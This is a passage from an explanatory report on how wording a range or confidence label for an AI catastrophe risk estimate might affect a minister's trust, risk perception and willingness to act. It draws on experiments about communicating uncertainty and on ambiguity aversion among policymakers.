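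A minister with no firm opinion who is told that the risk is "5%" would probably stay close to that number, as the students in Dieckmann's study typically did after reading mock intelligence reports about terrorism. The precise figure is also unlikely to cause rash action, because officials in the experiment by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser were no keener to act when they read percentages instead of words. The main danger is a later loss of trust. If next year's study puts the AI risk at 12%, the minister may wonder why nobody mentioned that possibility. In the vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues, a government representative who had given a single number lost more trust when it proved wrong than one who had not.

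For an estimate given as "5%, range 1 to 20%", the predictions for trust come from the British news experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. The prediction that perceived risk would rise comes mainly from the students in Dieckmann's study, whose typical estimate was 13% when the report gave 5% with a range of 1 to 10%. The insurers studied by Cabantous and colleagues also gave extra weight to the upper end. A minister who thinks the risk is higher would probably be more willing to impose the rule, but this is a guess, because no experiment has compared officials' decisions after reading a point estimate with their decisions after reading a range.

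For the format "5%, low confidence", the prediction about trust in the number is based on the "low quality" labels that Schneider and colleagues tested. They did not measure trust in a named source, so the prediction about trust in the agency is based on the unquantified caveats in the British news experiments. The effect on perceived risk depends on how the minister responds to the doubt. Under Ellsberg's rule, a minister who gives the best estimate a weight of 0.4 and imagines a worst case of 50% would treat the risk as 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50% = 32%. A minister who dismisses the estimate would return to their earlier belief.

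Policymakers seem likely to delay when an estimate is labelled "low confidence", because the label suggests that the evidence could improve. President Bush cited low confidence as one of his reasons not to bomb the Syrian reactor. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that officials at the National War College were more willing to wait when analysts said their estimate could change. An agency that expects to know no more in a year should therefore say so, or the minister may wait for better evidence.

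The wording **"Experts' estimates run from 1 to 20%"** omits the best estimate. When van der Bles and colleagues left the best estimate out of an unemployment figure, trust in the figure fell by about half a point. The wording also shows the minister that experts disagree. *Learning from and about scientists* reports an experiment with 2,545 people in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change made scientists seem more credible, especially more skilled. This credibility gain accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on people's beliefs. A minister who sees a twentyfold disagreement may draw the opposite conclusion, that the experts don't know their subject.

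The agency that compiled the estimates might escape blame, or even seem more honest for reporting them all. Most experiments can't test this because the people who disagree are also the source of the number. The effect on perceived risk is uncertain too. Conflicting estimates raised it for the typical insurer and slightly lowered it for readers of sea-level forecasts. As for delay, officials at the War College wanted more information when analysts disagreed, though mainly when the analysts did not expect further work to change their estimate.

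The words around the number may also matter. "Unlikely" tends to make people think of outcomes beyond those forecast, but *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* reports that "a small probability" rarely does. A minister may therefore take the risk of a catastrophe less seriously if a report calls it "unlikely (5%)" than if it gives "a small probability (5%)".

### What 1 to 20% amounts to

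A minister can turn the range into one number in several ways, and the results differ enough to decide the policy. Suppose the safety test would halve the risk of catastrophe, and the minister would accept its cost to remove five percentage points of risk. The test is then worthwhile if the risk exceeds 10%.

| How the minister reads "1 to 20%" | Calculation | Result | Impose the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
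| Geometric mean | √(1 × 20) | About 4.5% | No |
| Midpoint | (1 + 20) ÷ 2 | 10.5% | Just |
| Weighted towards the upper end (*a* = 0.7) | 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 1 | 14.3% | Yes |

The geometric mean of 1% and 20% is about 4.5%, which is the midpoint for somebody who thinks in multiples. Going from 1% to 4.5% multiplies the risk by about 4.5, and so does going from 4.5% to 20%. AI Impacts used something like this average to interpret the answers of people who had clicked a button for a range of probabilities. The agency's best estimate of 5% is close to it, so a forecaster who thinks in multiples would see "5%, range 1 to 20%" as roughly symmetrical. A minister who thinks in percentage points would see a best estimate near the bottom of its range and might suspect the agency of playing down the danger.

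The midpoint is right if the minister has two experts, one at 1% and the other at 20%, and finds them equally credible. The minister therefore has good reason to react differently to "5%, range 1 to 20%" and "experts' estimates run from 1 to 20%", even though the endpoints are the same. But the minister needs to know how many experts gave each estimate. If nine say 1% and one says 20%, the simple average is 2.9%, which is too low to make the rule worthwhile.

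The weighted figure depends on the illustrative *a* of 0.7, and no experiment has measured *a* for ministers considering an AI risk.

### Why ambiguity can favour action or delay

People often assume that ambiguity aversion makes policymakers more cautious. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti tested whether policymakers are ambiguity averse at all. They interviewed 80 people at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris, 43 of them climate negotiators, and offered them bets on the colour of a ball drawn from urns like Ellsberg's. They added an urn that held only red balls according to one expert and only black according to another. Participants chose which colour to bet on and could win €50, though the researchers paid only one in 50 participants.

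The policymakers were generally ambiguity averse, and difficulty calculating probabilities did not seem to explain this. Berger and Bosetti note that ambiguity aversion implies stricter environmental policies when the science is uncertain. That is true if the uncertainty is about the harm from doing nothing, but if the policy's benefit is just as uncertain, the same aversion can make policymakers less willing to adopt it.

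The weighting model shows how. Suppose again that the minister will impose the safety test if it removes at least five percentage points of risk, but that nobody knows how well the test works. It might cut the risk by anywhere from 10% to 90%. The minister judges each option by its own best and worst ends, with *a* at 0.7:

| What is uncertain | Effective risk without the rule | With the rule | Points removed |
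|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the risk is 10.5% and the rule halves it) | 10.5% | 5.3% | 5.3 |
| Only the risk (1 to 20%) | 14.3% | 7.2% | 7.2 |
| Only the rule's effect (a cut of 10 to 90%) | 10.5% | 6.9% | 3.6 |
| Both | 14.3% | 12.6% | 1.7 |

Ambiguity aversion strengthens the case for the rule when only the risk is uncertain, but the same minister rejects the rule when only its effect is uncertain. The rule looks worst when both are uncertain, because in its worst case the risk is 20% and the test hardly reduces it. A minister who assumes the same true risk when comparing the two options might be less pessimistic. But an agency that gives a range for the risk and says nothing about the rule's effect could still push an ambiguity-averse minister toward or away from the rule, depending on how uncertain that effect seems.

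A national rule may also fail if other countries don't adopt it. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues studied a similar game, in which a group succeeded only if its members contributed enough in total. Theory predicts that people who focus on the worst case will contribute more when the chance of success and the necessary effort are ambiguous. In a representative sample of 1,500 people in Spain, ambiguity had no effect on contributions on average. A wide AI risk range may likewise have no clear overall effect on ministers' willingness to act.

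A minister who waits until 2030 will know whether AI progress has been slow or rapid. That is valuable because the median expert's estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid case. But the median expert also puts the chance of an AI catastrophe before the end of 2030 at 1% if progress is rapid, and acting earlier might have avoided some of that risk.

### Wider ranges and no data to bound them

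The predictions for the briefing are based on studies of much narrower ranges. The upper end of the range was about three times the lower end in the COVID-19 survey by Kerr and colleagues, and four times in the insurance experiment. It is 20 times the lower end in the briefing, and 250 times between Lohn's two groups. The insurance results are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to "0.1 to 25%".

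Wider ranges also make the predictions less definite. For a range of 1 to 20%, the weighted figure of 14.3% is about three times the geometric mean. For 0.1 to 25%, the weighted figure of 17.5% is 11 times the geometric mean of 1.6%. Nobody can predict whether the second range would leave ministers relaxed or alarmed without knowing how they read ranges.

An AI catastrophe also has no past cases to count, so nobody can calculate how wide the range should be. Lohn argues that the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance and that a single probability hides how much is unknown. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, but a guess based on the three visible sides would put it at one in three.

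Lohn would report the equivalent of all three figures for AI risk. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, and *Plausibility* is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. An expert's probability is the evidence for a catastrophe as a share of all the evidence the expert has. An expert who says "5%" and claims to know half of what is relevant has a Belief of 2.5% and a Plausibility of 52.5%. If the expert claims to know only a tenth, the figures are 0.5% and 90.5%.

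Such numbers would be more informative than "5%, low confidence" because they separate the estimate from the expert's ignorance. They could also be alarming, and Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy. Some people in the experiment by Viscusi and colleagues adopted the worst figure they saw. A minister who did that here would treat the risk as 90.5%, which the expert never meant. Lohn's more modest suggestion is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Researchers could easily test this with officials, but apparently nobody has.

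The lack of data also affects how credible a range seems. Rude and colleagues' participants preferred ranges for random outcomes and precise numbers for knowable ones. An AI catastrophe fits neither category. Much of the uncertainty is about facts that exist or could be discovered, but that no expert knows yet. Ministers could therefore disagree about whether "5%" or "1 to 20%" is more credible.

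An honest agency would have to add that the true risk may lie outside the range. That caveat could undo the benefit of giving a range, as the admission about storm surges did in Howe and colleagues' sea-level experiment.

### Sources with interests at stake

In most of the experiments the number came from a neutral or unnamed source, but many people who estimate AI risk have a stake in how high the estimate is. An AI company may give a low figure to avoid regulation or a high one to make its products sound powerful. Researchers who study catastrophic risks depend on funders who take those risks seriously. When industry experts gave a range, 32% of the people living near factories in Johnson's study attributed it to deception, and ministers might suspect the same of a range from an AI company.

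The public seems to distinguish between sources. In a US survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, people's top first choices to decide how AI should develop were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies. AI companies came fourth. The survey did not measure whose risk estimates people believe, but it suggests that a range from a scientific panel would be received better than the same range from a company.

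Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He called the questions about extinction "baseless speculation" because they did not specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern. Adding a range or a confidence statement would not answer van Erven's objection, because he rejected the questions themselves.

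### Officials instead of survey panels

Most of the evidence comes from members of the public, and officials may respond differently. Kertzer compared how political elites and ordinary citizens responded to the same experiments, and found a significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) re-examined these comparisons in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. They pointed out that if many of the experiments influenced neither group, finding few differences is weak evidence that the two groups respond alike.

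The best evidence on ranges comes from a study at the conference where Berger and Bosetti ran their urn experiment. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues recruited 217 policymakers there, more than half of them active negotiators. The policymakers estimated the probabilities of various levels of global warming by 2100. They then saw climate model forecasts for a particular emissions path and estimated the probabilities again for that path.

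All of them saw the average forecast and a range that covered 90% of the models. Some also saw a dot for each model outside the range, and others saw a dot for every model. These were the main results:

- 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, and 61% moved towards them.
- On average, their new estimates stayed closer to their earlier beliefs than to the forecasts.
- Those who saw every model's forecast generally moved closer to the scientific information.
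- They found all three formats equally credible, at about 4.6 out of 7.

A comparison group of 140 business students started with similar beliefs but moved further towards the forecasts, and the format made no significant difference to them. An experiment on students alone would not have revealed the advantage of showing every model. The policymakers were also more confident in their initial beliefs. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's official position.

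For the AI briefing, this suggests that a minister who already thinks the risk is 1% might move only a little after reading "5%, range 1 to 20%", even if the agency seems fully credible. Showing each expert's estimate as a dot along with the range might help. But the climate models' forecasts clustered, so the dots showed policymakers where most of them lay. AI experts' estimates might form two distant groups, and ministers could side with the group nearer their own view. The study also had no group that saw only a single number, so it can't show whether the range itself made policymakers more or less willing to change their minds.

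### Whether a range protects credibility or invites dismissal

People who work on AI risk have drawn optimistic conclusions from the research on trust. AI Impacts' 2024 *Paper Summary* described the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues and concluded that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine." It recommended ranges over verbal caveats and argued that communicators should state uncertainty openly rather than try to compensate for the public's biases.

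That is a fair reading of the experiments, but they concerned official statistics and other measured quantities. AI Impacts itself noted that they did not cover numbers that express beliefs, such as estimates of an AI catastrophe. An AI expert who says "1 to 20%" can often explain the range only with a chain of arguments, rather than with a survey like the one behind a statistician's range for unemployment.

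Still, a range would probably protect an agency's credibility. Ministers will hear other estimates, and a minister who was told only "5%" may feel misled after meeting experts who say 0.1% or 25%. Ministers who doubt that AI is dangerous may trust the agency more for admitting uncertainty, as sceptical readers did in Dries and colleagues' experiments on vaccines and extreme weather.

A range may also be easier for ministers to dismiss. Some people in Johnson and Slovic's focus groups thought that anybody could have guessed a range as wide as the EPA's, and ministers could say the same of "1 to 20%". Each side can also quote the end of the range that helps its case, so a company lobbying against the safety test can cite 1% and a campaign group can cite 20%. The motivated reasoning studies in *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) suggest that ministers may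 favour one end without noticing, by assuming that the values that suit their politics are the most likely.

Both cases may be right, because a minister can respect the agency for its honesty and still ignore its estimate. There is fairly strong evidence that ranges have small effects on trust, at least for ordinary subjects, so the greater danger is probably that ministers trust the range and read into it what they already believed. Dieckmann and colleagues found that this tendency weakened when people learned how to interpret the range correctly. Scientists can say which values in a climate range most models support. An agency can report how many experts chose each value in an AI risk range, but the experts disagree about which values are likely, so the agency cannot offer a correct interpretation.
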